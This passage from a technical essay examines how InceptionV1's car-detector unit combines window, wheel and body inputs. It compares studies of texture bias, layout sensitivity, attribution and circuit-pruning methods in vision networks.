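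The car circuit is probably less affected than the boundary example, because its expanded weights skip a single bottleneck rather than a whole layer of units that detect opposite cases. Cancellation also tends to hide connections, and the three car kernels are large. The rest of the ranking is more likely to be wrong, since a unit with an important but conditional effect could have small expanded weights and be overlooked. *Visualizing Weights* suggests some remedies, such as computing the derivative on particular images with the ReLU in place, or finding the most that one unit could excite another, but leaves them for later work.

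### The other 12,725 weights

A unit in the 5×5 branch of 4c has 5 × 5 × 512 = 12,800 expanded weights. The three kernels in the table contain 75 of them, or about 0.6%. The rest connect the unit to the other 509 units of 4b.

The car detector has only 600 weights of its own, in its 24 kernels over the bottleneck channels. It shares the bottleneck's 512 × 24 = 12,288 weights with the other 63 units of its branch. The 12,800 expanded weights are combinations of these, so training could not adjust them individually.

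Some of the small weights are therefore probably a side effect of the bottleneck. The car detector can't use the window signal in a channel without also picking up everything else that feeds that channel, and it can only cancel the unwanted part with other channels, which carry mixtures of their own. If the bottleneck's weights were random, a car detector that concentrated as much as possible on a single 4b unit, at one position of the kernel, would still have about 95% of its squared weight on the other 511 units. Training presumably found a much better bottleneck than a random one, but that bottleneck had to serve 64 units at once.

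Weights that arise as a side effect can still matter on real images. Suppose that on some photograph a tenth of the remaining inputs are active, each with an activation of 1, and that their weights have an average size of 0.01. This gives about 1,270 terms. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.36. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 12.7. If the window, wheel and body units contribute 10 on the same photograph, the small weights could account for anything from a negligible share of the total to more than half. Their share depends on whether their signs correlate with what is in the image, which we can't tell from the largest kernels.

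If the signs of the small weights do correlate with what is in the image, these weights might add evidence for cars from other units, such as those that respond weakly to glass, shiny metal or asphalt. The network would then have spread its window and wheel signals over many units, of which the three labelled ones are only the most visible. Small negative weights from hundreds of units for fur, leaves or faces might keep the car detector at zero on photographs without cars. None of these weights would rank near the top, but together they might matter as much as the wheel weights. A few dozen medium-sized weights might also let an unrelated object activate the unit moderately. Olah and colleagues treat the car detector as a pure unit, but its three largest kernels would look the same if it also responded somewhat to other objects.

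*Visualizing Weights* acknowledges this problem. It generally looks at the largest weights, finds it impractical to go far into the long tail of small ones, and says that how much the small ones matter is unknown. It takes the existence of polysemantic units as a sign that they could matter a lot. Networks trained to have few connections might avoid this problem, but whether findings about them apply to ordinary networks was still speculative in 2021. Looking at more inputs helps only a little. The interactive diagrams in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* show 50 inputs per unit, which for the car detector would cover 1,250 weights, just under a tenth of the total.

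One picture in *Visualizing Weights* does take all 512 inputs into account. At each of the 25 positions of the kernel, a unit has 512 weights, one per input. For a car unit, the article optimizes an image for each position to maximize the sum of all 512 activations in 4b, each multiplied by its weight at that position. The article doesn't number the unit, but it is presumably 4c:447. In the resulting grid of 25 images, the upper ones show windows and the lower ones show wheels.

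This makes the basic layout more credible, because no one had to pick three inputs first. It gives less evidence about the small weights. The optimization follows whatever raises the sum fastest, usually the few largest weights, so thousands of small ones could have other effects that don't appear in the image. The article warns that the method misses cases where one position responds to several very different things. The method also shows only what raises the sum at each position, so any inhibition by misplaced wheels or windows does not appear.

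Olah and colleagues see falsifiability as the great advantage of circuits, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In the same essay, they announced such a test for the dog-head circuit. They report no ablation of the car circuit and don't measure what share of the car detector's activation comes from its three main inputs. That share could be nine tenths or one third on a typical photograph of a car.

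## What kind of combination the car detector computes

Positive weights from both windows and wheels are consistent with several kinds of combination. The car detector could compute a logical AND, which is active only when both parts are present, or an OR, which is active when either is present. It could also compute a weighted sum, in which each part adds some evidence and a lot of one makes up for a lack of the other. Olah and colleagues report that InceptionV1 contains circuits for AND, OR and XOR (one or the other, but not both) over high-level visual features, but they don't classify the car circuit in these terms.

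### A toy car detector

An invented unit with round numbers makes the arithmetic easiest to follow. Its window kernel has weights of +1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row. Its wheel kernel has the reverse, and all other weights are zero. The table shows the unit's activation at one position for two biases, with each part active at 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Input | Weighted sum | Activation with bias −1.5 | Activation with bias −0.5 |
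|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car: windows on top, wheels at the bottom | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Windows on top, no wheels | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wheels at the bottom, no windows | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Upside-down car | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows on top, active at 3, no wheels | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Windows on top and at the bottom, both active at 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −1.5, the unit behaves like an AND if each part detector's activation is either 0 or 1. But a window activation of 3 makes the unit respond without any wheels, and three times as strongly as it does when windows and wheels are both at 1. With a bias of −0.5, an activation of 1 from either detector is enough to make the unit respond.

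Let $w$ and $h$ be the activations of windows and wheels in their proper places, and let $\theta$ be the threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. The activation is then

$$a=\max(0,\;w+h-\theta)$$

If neither part's activation exceeds some maximum $m$, the unit activates only when both parts are active if $\theta$ is between $m$ and $2m$. When $\theta$ is below $m$, one strongly active part is enough. The same weights can therefore give an AND-like or an OR-like unit, depending on the bias and on how active the inputs get. A ReLU has no upper limit, so we can't determine $m$ from the weights into the car detector and would have to measure it on photographs.

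Even in the AND-like case, the unit simply adds the two parts' contributions once it is above the threshold, so windows at 2 and wheels at 1 give the same activation as windows at 1 and wheels at 2. The OR-like case is imperfect too. A proper OR would give the same output for one part as for both, but the toy unit gives 0.5 for one part and 1.5 for both. Other positive weights wouldn't fix this, because the slope of $\max(0,z)$ never decreases as $z$ grows, so the second part always adds at least as much as it would have added alone. A single unit of this kind can't compute XOR either, because if each part alone pushes the sum above zero, both together push it higher.

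The real detector has a third main input, the car-body unit. Suppose the toy unit also gets +1 from a car body at the bottom. With a bias of −1.5, any two of the three parts are now enough to activate the unit, so it still responds to a car whose wheels are behind a hedge. A strict AND would miss cars with hidden parts, which are common in real photographs.

On a given photograph, the total contribution of the other 509 inputs acts like a change in the bias. If they add 1 to the toy unit's sum, its threshold drops from 1.5 to 0.5, and a window alone is enough. If they subtract 1, even windows and wheels together are not enough. So the car detector may behave like an AND on one image and like an OR on another.

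The bottleneck before the 5×5 kernels adds a second ReLU, but it works at one position at a time, so it can't combine a window at one position with a wheel at another. If 4c:447 is in the 5×5 branch, as its number suggests, the contributions from the kernel's 25 positions add up. Only the final threshold can then make the effect of windows above depend on wheels below, unless the 4b units, which have large receptive fields, have already mixed the two parts.

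The car detector therefore combines windows above with wheels below by computing a weighted tally with a threshold. How close this comes to an AND depends on the detector's bias and on how strongly its inputs usually activate. Olah and colleagues report neither, but anyone can read the bias from the public network and measure the activations.

### The threshold also affects sensitivity to layout

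The table covers only one position of the grid, and for the upside-down car the other positions matter too.

Suppose the upside-down car has its wheels in row 5 of the grid and its windows in row 9. At row 7, halfway between them, both parts are in the wrong places and the sum is −2. But at row 11, the kernel covers rows 9 to 13, so the windows are in its top row, where they count in favour of a car, and the wheels are out of range. The sum there is 1. It is also 1 at row 3, where the wheels are in the kernel's bottom row and the windows are out of range.

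With a bias of −1.5, the upside-down car produces no activity anywhere, because neither position reaches the threshold. With a bias of −0.5, the OR-like unit has an activation of 0.5 at both positions, so it still responds to the upside-down car, but above and below it instead of in the middle. Its activations along the column through the car add up to 1, compared with 1.5 for an upright car. A later layer that only adds up the map would barely distinguish the two.

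To be sensitive to layout, a unit therefore needs a threshold high enough that a single part can't activate it, as well as a kernel with windows above and wheels below.

Inhibition has a similar limit. In the middle of a façade with rows of windows, it keeps the toy unit at zero however strongly the window detector responds. Just below the lowest row, though, the kernel covers windows only at its top, so a strong window response would still activate the unit.

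### Dog heads: joining two cases

The dog-head circuit in the same network combines its inputs differently. It spans four layers, from 3b to 4c, and handles heads facing left or right. According to Olah and colleagues, the network keeps two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for each direction. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the contrast between them. The circuit ends in units that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

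Windows and wheels are different parts of one object and normally appear together. A left-facing head and a right-facing head are alternatives, and a single head is never both. Joining them calls for something like an OR, which one ReLU unit can't compute properly, but two steps can. In another invented example, let $L$ and $R$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. Each pathway subtracts $k$ times the other's evidence, and a final unit adds the results:

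$$U=\max(0,\,L-kR)+\max(0,\,R-kL)$$

If only one of $L$ and $R$ is 1, $U$ is 1. If both are 1 and $k=0.5$, each pathway outputs 0.5 and $U$ is still 1, so the circuit computes an OR. If both are 1 and $k=1$, the pathways cancel and $U$ is 0, which makes it an XOR. Olah and colleagues note that mutual inhibition gives the real circuit some XOR-like properties, but they don't report how complete the cancellation is. Since the kernels are small, the responses to two dogs facing each other from opposite sides of a photograph shouldn't cancel.

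The network could have simply added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared. That would also detect heads facing either way, but it would respond to a jumble of those parts as well. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the network instead learned separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The separation isn't complete, because some head parts also influence the later head detectors directly.

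The joining step also depends on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final units over areas that extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts end up at the same point. Separate left-facing and right-facing cases are less necessary for the car detector, because a car seen from the side has its windows above its wheels whichever way it faces.

### Classifiers that ignore arrangement

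Both circuits suggest that the network uses the positions of parts. Around the time Olah's team was studying them, other researchers found that image classifiers can do well without this information.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built classifiers that can't use the arrangement of distant parts. They started from ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN) deeper than InceptionV1, and kept its receptive fields small by replacing many of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels. These classifiers, called BagNets, compute evidence for each class separately in every small patch of the image, then average it over all patches, so moving the patches around would not change the average.

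With patches of 33×33 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17×17 patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. When a car fills the frame, even the larger patches are too small to include both its windows and its wheels, so the network can't check one against the other.

In Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle for a model of this kind than an ordinary photograph of one. The model only adds up evidence, without the threshold that could make the effect of windows depend on wheels in 4c:447.

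They also tested whether ordinary classifiers add up evidence in this way. Let $\ell(\mathbf{x})$ be the score of a class for image $\mathbf{x}$, and let $\delta_i$ be a change that masks patch $i$. If the evidence simply adds up, masking several distant patches at once costs as much as masking each one separately and adding the losses:

$$\ell(\mathbf{x})-\ell\Big(\mathbf{x}+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(\mathbf{x})-\ell(\mathbf{x}+\delta_i)\big)$$

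The toy car detector with a bias of −1.5 fails this test. Hiding either the windows or the wheels lowers its output by 0.5, but hiding both also lowers it by only 0.5 instead of 1. For VGG-16, another convolutional network from 2014, the two sides of the equation agreed well for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between parts.

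VGG-16 also classified scrambled photographs well. Brendel and Bethge scrambled them with an algorithm that keeps an image's local features but destroys its overall shape. The network's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images much harder to recognize. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so this result can't be extended to them. The study also didn't test InceptionV1, and VGG-16 is the network that behaves most like a BagNet.

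### Texture against shape

A better-known experiment did include InceptionV1, under its original name, GoogLeNet. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common idea that networks combine edges into shapes such as wheels and car windows, and those shapes into cars. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, to give objects the wrong texture, such as elephant skin on a cat. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 texture images, they made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, including cars.

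A response counted as a shape decision if it matched the object's outline and as a texture decision if it matched the surface. The shape bias is the share of shape decisions among the two:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People scored 95.9%. GoogLeNet scored 31.2%, so more than two thirds of its decisions followed the texture. The other networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

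These preferences come from the training data as much as from the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%. BagNets did badly on this version of ImageNet. With 9×9 patches, their top-five accuracy dropped from 70.0% on ordinary photographs to 10.0%, while a normal ResNet-50's accuracy dropped only from 92.9% to 79.0%.

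The result for GoogLeNet may be consistent with the car circuit, although it seems to contradict it. For man-made objects, the "textures" were often pictures of the same object repeated many times, such as rows of bottles. A "car texture" of this kind would presumably be full of wheels and windows, so a network with good wheel and window detectors could well classify it as "car", and that would count as a texture decision.

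*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection. The texture images carried over colours and bits of local shape. The repainting also covered the background, so the texture covered a larger area than the object, which favours networks that add up evidence over the whole image. People answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that the pictures don't fully separate shape from texture, because what counts as shape or texture depends on the style-transfer model.

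Burgert and colleagues avoided the forced choice by removing one kind of information at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images. CLIP is a newer network trained on images paired with text.

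| | Tiles shuffled, 3×3 | Tiles shuffled, 6×6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because by their own measurements the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5% must come from this difference in strength. They also acknowledge that the shuffle creates artificial edges between tiles, which could confuse a network for other reasons.

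The difference between the two shuffles is more informative about part detectors. The tiles are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and 37 in the 6×6 grid. On a car that fills the frame, a wheel is roughly 30 pixels across, so the finer grid cuts through nearly every wheel, while the coarser grid leaves many whole or nearly whole. The basic ResNet-50 loses little accuracy when large pieces of an object move around and a lot when small ones do, as one would expect of a network that relies on recognizable parts but depends less on the overall layout.

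The network may still use whether windows are above wheels. A 75-pixel tile can contain a window and the wheel below it, and shuffling the tiles would then leave that arrangement intact. The 6×6 shuffle would usually separate the window from the wheel, but it also damages the parts themselves, so either change could have caused the drop in accuracy.

### Same pieces, different animal

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make 72 pairs of pictures, covering nine kinds of animal. The two pictures in each pair were made of the same 16 square tiles in different orders, so one might show a wolf and the other an elephant.

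A network gets credit for a pair only if it recognizes both pictures:

$$\text{CSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{both pictures of pair } i \text{ are right}\big]$$

CSS stands for "configural shape score". A network that used only the content of the tiles would give the same answer for both pictures, so it could classify half of all pictures correctly and still score zero. Random guessing would score about 1%.

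ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, or 12 pairs out of 72. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, or at most four pairs. ResNet-50 is therefore somewhat sensitive to arrangement, but it usually fails when arrangement is the only cue. Among newer networks, SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, scored 77.78%, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, scored 61.11%. Both are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and let distant patches exchange information directly. That architecture isn't enough to produce a high score, because a transformer trained on ordinary labels scored only 23.61%, with about the same ImageNet accuracy as SigLIP.

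Doshi and colleagues also compared the activations of whole layers. In EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring network, two pictures made of the same tiles had similar activations in the early layers. From just past the middle, the category began to affect how similar the activations were, and by the last layers sharing tiles had no effect. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same tiles remained the most similar through the last layer.

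A network with a higher shape bias isn't necessarily more sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. Training on repainted images raised the shape bias considerably in this study but had little or no effect on the anagram score. *The Shape of Events* (2026) similarly reports that when tiles were shuffled and rotated, a network trained on repainted images lost accuracy at about the same rate as an ordinary one. A network can apparently learn to ignore misleading textures without learning how the parts of an object fit together.

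The anagrams also have limits. They are generated paintings of animals, not cars, whereas most of these networks trained on photographs. Doshi and colleagues note that they tested the layout of whole objects, not how networks build objects from parts.

### How a unit can check layout when the classifier mostly doesn't

These experiments measured a network's outputs or the similarity of whole layers, not the activation of a single unit such as 4c:447. Their results are all compatible with a layout-sensitive car detector, because that detector is only one of many influences on the label.

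Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car detector adds 2 points to the score for "minivan", while units for paint, glass, headlights and road add 4. The best competing label has 3 points. If scrambling the photograph reduces the car detector's output to zero, "minivan" still wins by 4 to 3. Accuracy doesn't change, even though the car detector's output has fallen as far as it can. Accuracy drops only on images where the decision was close or where scrambling also weakens the other evidence.

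Sensitivity to layout also depends on scale. A BagNet ignores where its patches are, but its units can require a particular arrangement within a patch, such as a curved edge around a hub. The car detector could work the same way at a larger scale, requiring a specific layout inside its 5×5 kernel and a much looser one beyond it. The network's last step averages each unit's map, which removes information about where the unit was active but doesn't undo the layout check that activated it.

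ImageNet gives a classifier little reason to check consistently how wheels and windows are arranged. Its photographs rarely show wheels and windows that belong to separate objects, so the presence of both is usually enough evidence of a vehicle. Checking the arrangement would still help with exceptions, such as a bicycle leaning against a shop front.

One could test this directly by recording the activation of 4c:447 on photographs of cars, first intact, then with the windows covered, the wheels covered, or both. If covering either part brings the activation close to zero, the unit is AND-like on those photographs. If the drops from covering each part alone add up to the drop from covering both, the unit simply adds the evidence from the two parts. Swapping the positions of the intact windows and wheels would then test whether the unit responds to their layout, provided one checks the whole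 activation map and not only the centre of the car.

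## Finding connections from the network's activity

The weights into the car detector, 4c:447, are the same for every photograph, so they only show how a window or wheel unit could affect it. The actual effect also depends on how active that unit is on a given photograph. Attribution estimates this effect for particular images.

In the simplest case, a lower unit adds its activation times the connecting weight to the upper unit's sum. The table gives invented numbers for one position in a photograph of a parked car.

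| Lower unit | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank tracks | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Wheels | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Shiny metal | 0.1 | 12 | 1.2 |

The tank-track and fur units have the largest weights, but both are inactive on this photograph, so they contribute nothing. The shiny-metal unit has the smallest weight but contributes more than half as much as the wheel unit.

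Multiplying by the activation also removes the arbitrary scale that makes rankings by weight unreliable.

Between 4b and 4c, signals also pass through the bottleneck and its ReLU, so a single weight isn't enough. Researchers instead use the gradient, the rate at which the upper unit's activation changes when the lower unit's activation changes slightly. They compute it on a real photograph, keeping each ReLU on or off as it is for that photograph. This corrects one error of the expanded kernels. In the earlier example with channels A and B, channel B is off, so the gradient excludes it and correctly gives the wheel unit a contribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

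However, the gradient describes only small changes, and removing a unit is a large one. Take the toy car detector with a bias of −1.5, and let windows and wheels both be active at 1 in their proper places. The detector's activation is 0.5. Three common ways of dividing up the credit give three different answers:

| Method | Windows | Wheels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
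| Drop after setting one input to zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Above the threshold, the gradient for each part is 1. Removing either part lowers the activation from 0.5 to zero, and the ReLU keeps it from going lower. Integrated gradients raises all inputs together from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. The toy unit stays off for the first three quarters of that path, so the average is 0.25. Of the three methods, only this one gives shares that add up to the activation. The ranking is the same in all three rows, which is enough for a method that only sorts units, but a statement such as "wheels provide 40% of the car signal" would depend on the method.

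In real networks, a unit's activity can differ considerably from its contribution to the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much each hidden unit of ResNet-50 contributed to the score of the network's top class for each of 50,000 photographs. In every layer they examined, fewer units accounted for most of the contributions than for most of the activity, and some highly active units lowered the score. The study measured contributions to the class score, not to other hidden units, so it doesn't find connections like the one from wheels to cars. But it suggests that a wheel unit's strong response to a car is poor evidence that a later unit uses that response.

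### Cross-Layer Attribution

Rajaram and colleagues wanted to find the circuit for a concept from a handful of example images, without anyone inspecting units by hand. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA), first scores every pair of units in two successive layers. For a lower unit $m$ and an upper unit $n$, the score is

$$s_{mn}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{p}\;|a_m(p)|\;\frac{\partial\,\lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(p)}$$

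$X$ is the set of example images, and $p$ runs over the positions of the lower unit's map (the published pseudocode leaves this sum implicit). The norm $\lVert a_n\rVert_2$ reduces the upper unit's map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Positions where the upper unit is very active influence the gradient most. A lower unit scores high if it is active on the example images and making it slightly more active would strengthen the upper unit's response. For 4b and 4c, this gives a table of 512 × 512 = 262,144 scores.

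For a given image, the scores leading into an upper unit add up to the norm of that unit's map, apart from the effect of the biases. The table therefore divides each unit's response among its inputs, with negative entries for inputs that reduce it.

The method then chooses $k$ units in each layer:

1. In the lowest layer, keep the $k$ units with the highest total score into the whole next layer.
2. In each higher layer, keep the $k$ units with the highest total score from the units just kept below.
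3. Go back down. In each layer, choose again, this time by the total score into the units kept above.
4. Go up again, choosing by the total score from the units kept below.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full round changes nothing.

The result depends heavily on where the search starts. In this small example, with $k=1$ and invented scores, the rows are lower units and the columns are upper units:

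| | Car | Meadow | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Grass has the higher total, 6 against 5, so the search keeps it and then picks the meadow unit, which gets the most input from grass. When the search goes back down, grass is still the best input to the meadow unit, so the search stops. It never reaches the link from wheels to cars, although that link has the highest score in the table.

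With two layers, repeating the selection never lowers the total score of the chosen links, so the search eventually settles, though not always on the best set. The pseudocode doesn't guarantee this with three layers, because each new choice in the middle layer is based on only one neighbouring layer. One can construct score tables that make the search alternate forever between two sets.

The images alone guide the search, by activating some units and not others. No one specifies cars as the target or 4c:447 as the starting point. The calculation also doesn't use class scores, so CLA can find circuits for things that aren't output classes, such as cars in general.

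### Recovering the car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues tested CLA on the original InceptionV1, using 100 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. They applied it to layers 4b, 4c and 4d with $k$ set to 5. The five units chosen in 4b included the window unit (4b:237), the body unit (4b:491) and the wheel unit (4b:373). The five chosen in 4c included 4c:447.

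Had the method drawn five of the 512 units of 4b at random, the chance of getting all three named units would have been

$$\frac{5\times4\times3}{512\times511\times510}\approx 4.5\times10^{-7}$$

or about 4.5 in ten million. This makes the agreement look better than it is, because a search run on car photographs favours units that respond to cars, whether or not they feed 4c:447. If 25 units in 4b respond to something found on cars, five drawn from those 25 would include the three named units about once in 230 draws. If only ten do, the chance is one in twelve.

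The weight ranking and CLA aren't independent, since the gradient is a product of weights. A unit that responds to part of a car and has a large weight into a car detector should score high in both.

Still, the test could have failed, since the labels for the three part units rest partly on feature visualizations. If the wheel unit had been almost inactive on ordinary cars, or had mattered little to the units above it, CLA would not have selected it. The selection of the three part units is good evidence that they are active on real photographs of cars and that the chosen units in 4c respond more strongly because of them. It is weaker evidence about 4c:447, because the method picks units in 4b by their total score into all five chosen units of 4c. The score table has a column for 4c:447 alone, and sorting it would show how highly the three part units rank for that unit.

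The search also found units that the 2020 diagram lacks, and these may be the more interesting result. With $k$ at 5, it had to add two more units in 4b and four more in 4c, and Rajaram and colleagues describe all six as selective for car features. So 4c:447 is probably not the only unit in its layer that responds to cars. Rajaram and colleagues also report car-detecting units in 4d, where Olah and colleagues found no dedicated car detector.

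The user chooses how many units belong to the circuit by setting $k$, and every layer gets the same number. Rajaram and colleagues consider this fixed shape the method's main limitation. When they recomputed circuits at many sizes, the overlap between one size and the next (intersection over union) never fell below 0.85. If a circuit grew from 50 to 55 units per layer and kept all 50, for example, the overlap would still be only about 0.91. But they say the choice of units is less stable at very low values of $k$, and 5 may well be one of them.

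They also compared the units chosen by CLA with the most active units, in a version of InceptionV1 they retrained on composite pictures. The two sets differed a lot, which fits Melander and colleagues' finding that many active units contribute little.

### Pruning a network down to one unit

CLA ranks units, but a ranking doesn't show whether the top few are enough. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, asked what justifies choosing three kernels in the car circuit and ignoring the others, and how much of the car detector's behaviour would survive with only those three. They also pointed out that explaining the car detector by a wheel detector in the previous layer still leaves the wheel detector to be explained.

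Their method tries to remove as much of the network as possible without changing one chosen unit. Let $f(\theta;x)$ be the unit's response to image $x$ in the full network, whose weights are $\theta$. The aim is to find a reduced set $\bar\theta$ with at most $\kappa$ weights that minimizes the total change

$$\sum_x\big|f(\theta;x)-f(\bar\theta;x)\big|$$

Each weight either keeps its value or becomes zero. Hamblin and colleagues do not retrain the network, because they want to find a circuit that was already in it.

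There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. The method therefore gives each kernel a score, keeps the highest-scoring kernels and deletes the rest. Applying a kernel to a lower unit's map produces a map $z$ of its own, which the network then adds to the maps from the other kernels. The score that worked best is

$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|\,z_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{h,w}}\right|$$

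where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. This is activation times gradient again, but the gradient runs from the chosen unit all the way back to the kernel, through any number of layers. The absolute value means that a kernel can also score high by inhibiting the unit. CLA keeps the sign, so strong inhibitors end up at the bottom of its ranking.

Finally, to check the result, Hamblin and colleagues ran 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two per class, through the full and the reduced network and correlated the unit's responses. A correlation of 1 means that rescaling the reduced network's responses recovers the original ones.

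They did this for 60 randomly chosen units in each of five networks, including an Inception network, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels. In all five, choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the units better than choosing them by the size of their weights. This counts against choosing connections by weight, but less strongly for the car circuit. Over several layers, a kernel with large weights can still have little effect on the chosen unit because a later connection on its path is weak. Olah and colleagues ranked only the direct inputs of 4c:447, for which this can't happen in the same way.

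For a larger sample, the researchers pruned AlexNet separately for each of the 896 units in its last three convolutional layers. In a version trained to push many kernels towards zero, only 54% to 63% of the kernels in those layers were above a tiny threshold before pruning, which helps explain why every unit's correlation stayed above 0.99 with half of the kernels removed. With only 0.1% of their kernels left, some units still responded much as before, but about four fifths of the circuits no longer had any path from the image to the unit. A small circuit may therefore be enough for only some units, and we can't assume that the car detector is one of them.

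Unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer is one of the easy cases. It depends on 12,864 kernels, but keeping 13 was enough for its responses to stay highly correlated with the original ones. All 13 fit into one diagram that reaches down to the pixels. The strongest path through the diagram checks for a magenta dot at the middle right of the unit's field of view, though the unit's feature visualization looks much more complicated.

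### A circle detector taken apart

Pruning for a single image instead of 2,000 isolates the connections behind a unit's response to that image. Hamblin and colleagues used this method to separate the causes of polysemantic responses and to study how AlexNet builds a shape from simpler pieces. The shape study is a useful comparison for the car detector. In it, they examined unit 53 in the fourth convolutional layer, which seems to detect concentric circles.

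They drew quarter-circle arcs in many sizes and rotations and recorded the circle detector's response to each. Most arcs excited it. They then chose one arc that excited it strongly and pruned the network to preserve only that response. After pruning, the detector still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. A second circuit, pruned for an arc at a different rotation, behaved the same way, and the overlap between the two circuits' kernels was below 0.1 in every layer. The circle detector therefore combines mostly separate circuits for the different sides of a circle, each of which works for several sizes.

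Right-angled corners lowered the unit's sum below zero, even though a corner resembles an arc at both ends and might be expected to excite the unit a little. The network has connections that inhibit the unit in response to corners, which helps the unit respond to circles but not to squares. As with arcs, circuits pruned for corners at different angles shared few kernels.

This account of one unit is more thorough than any of 4c:447, though it covers a simpler shape and uses drawn images. The same procedure could be applied to the car detector, pruning first for a photograph in which a hedge hides the wheels, then for one in which only the wheels are visible. If the detector adds up evidence from separate parts, the two circuits should share few kernels between 4b and 4c. A simpler test would delete every direct input except the window, body and wheel units, and correlate the detector's new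 activations with the original ones. Hamblin and colleagues' worked examples all come from AlexNet, so this correlation is still unknown.

### Concepts spread over several units

All these methods treat the individual unit as the basic part of a network. If the network stores "wheel" as a pattern over several units that also carry other features, a circuit made of individual units would split the wheel concept across those units and mix it with unrelated features.

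*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) therefore uses groups of similar activation patterns as nodes. The method starts with photographs of one class, such as tow trucks. It divides each photograph into regions with similar activations at the highest layer, then splits those regions in the same way at each lower layer. The regions are cut out and passed through the network separately, and the resulting activations are clustered. Each cluster is a concept, and its centre $q$ is a typical pattern. The method needs no list of concepts beforehand, but a person still has to look at a cluster's regions to decide that they show wheels.

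To connect an earlier concept to a later one, the method first needs a direction $v$ that stands for the earlier concept. It trains a simple linear classifier to separate that concept's regions from random images, and takes the direction in which the classifier becomes more confident. It then asks whether nudging the earlier layer's activations $z$ in this direction would bring the later layer's activations $f(z)$ closer to the later concept's centre:

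$$S(x)=-\,\nabla_z\lVert f(z)-q\rVert_2\cdot v,\qquad e=\frac{\text{number of regions with }S(x)>0}{\text{number of regions}}$$

Here $x$ is a region belonging to the later concept, and $e$ is the strength of the connection. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but its explanation requires one.) The method repeats the test with different sets of random images and drops connections that aren't statistically significant.

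Unlike a weight, this score depends on real images, but it isn't multiplied by how strongly the earlier concept is present in them, as the attributions described above are. A region without any wheel can therefore count in favour of a connection from wheels if adding some wheel pattern would help. The score is also a share of regions, so a tiny effect in every region gives the maximum of 1, while a large effect in half of them gives 0.5.

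In VGG-16, the method found a middle-layer concept for a wheel on the road, which combined a concept for wheels with one for asphalt. If InceptionV1 combines them in a similar way, part of what looks like wheel detection in 4b may be a response to the road under the wheel. Kowal and colleagues also analysed InceptionV1, but for jays, and found that bird concepts in 5b drew on bird parts, branches and background in 4c.

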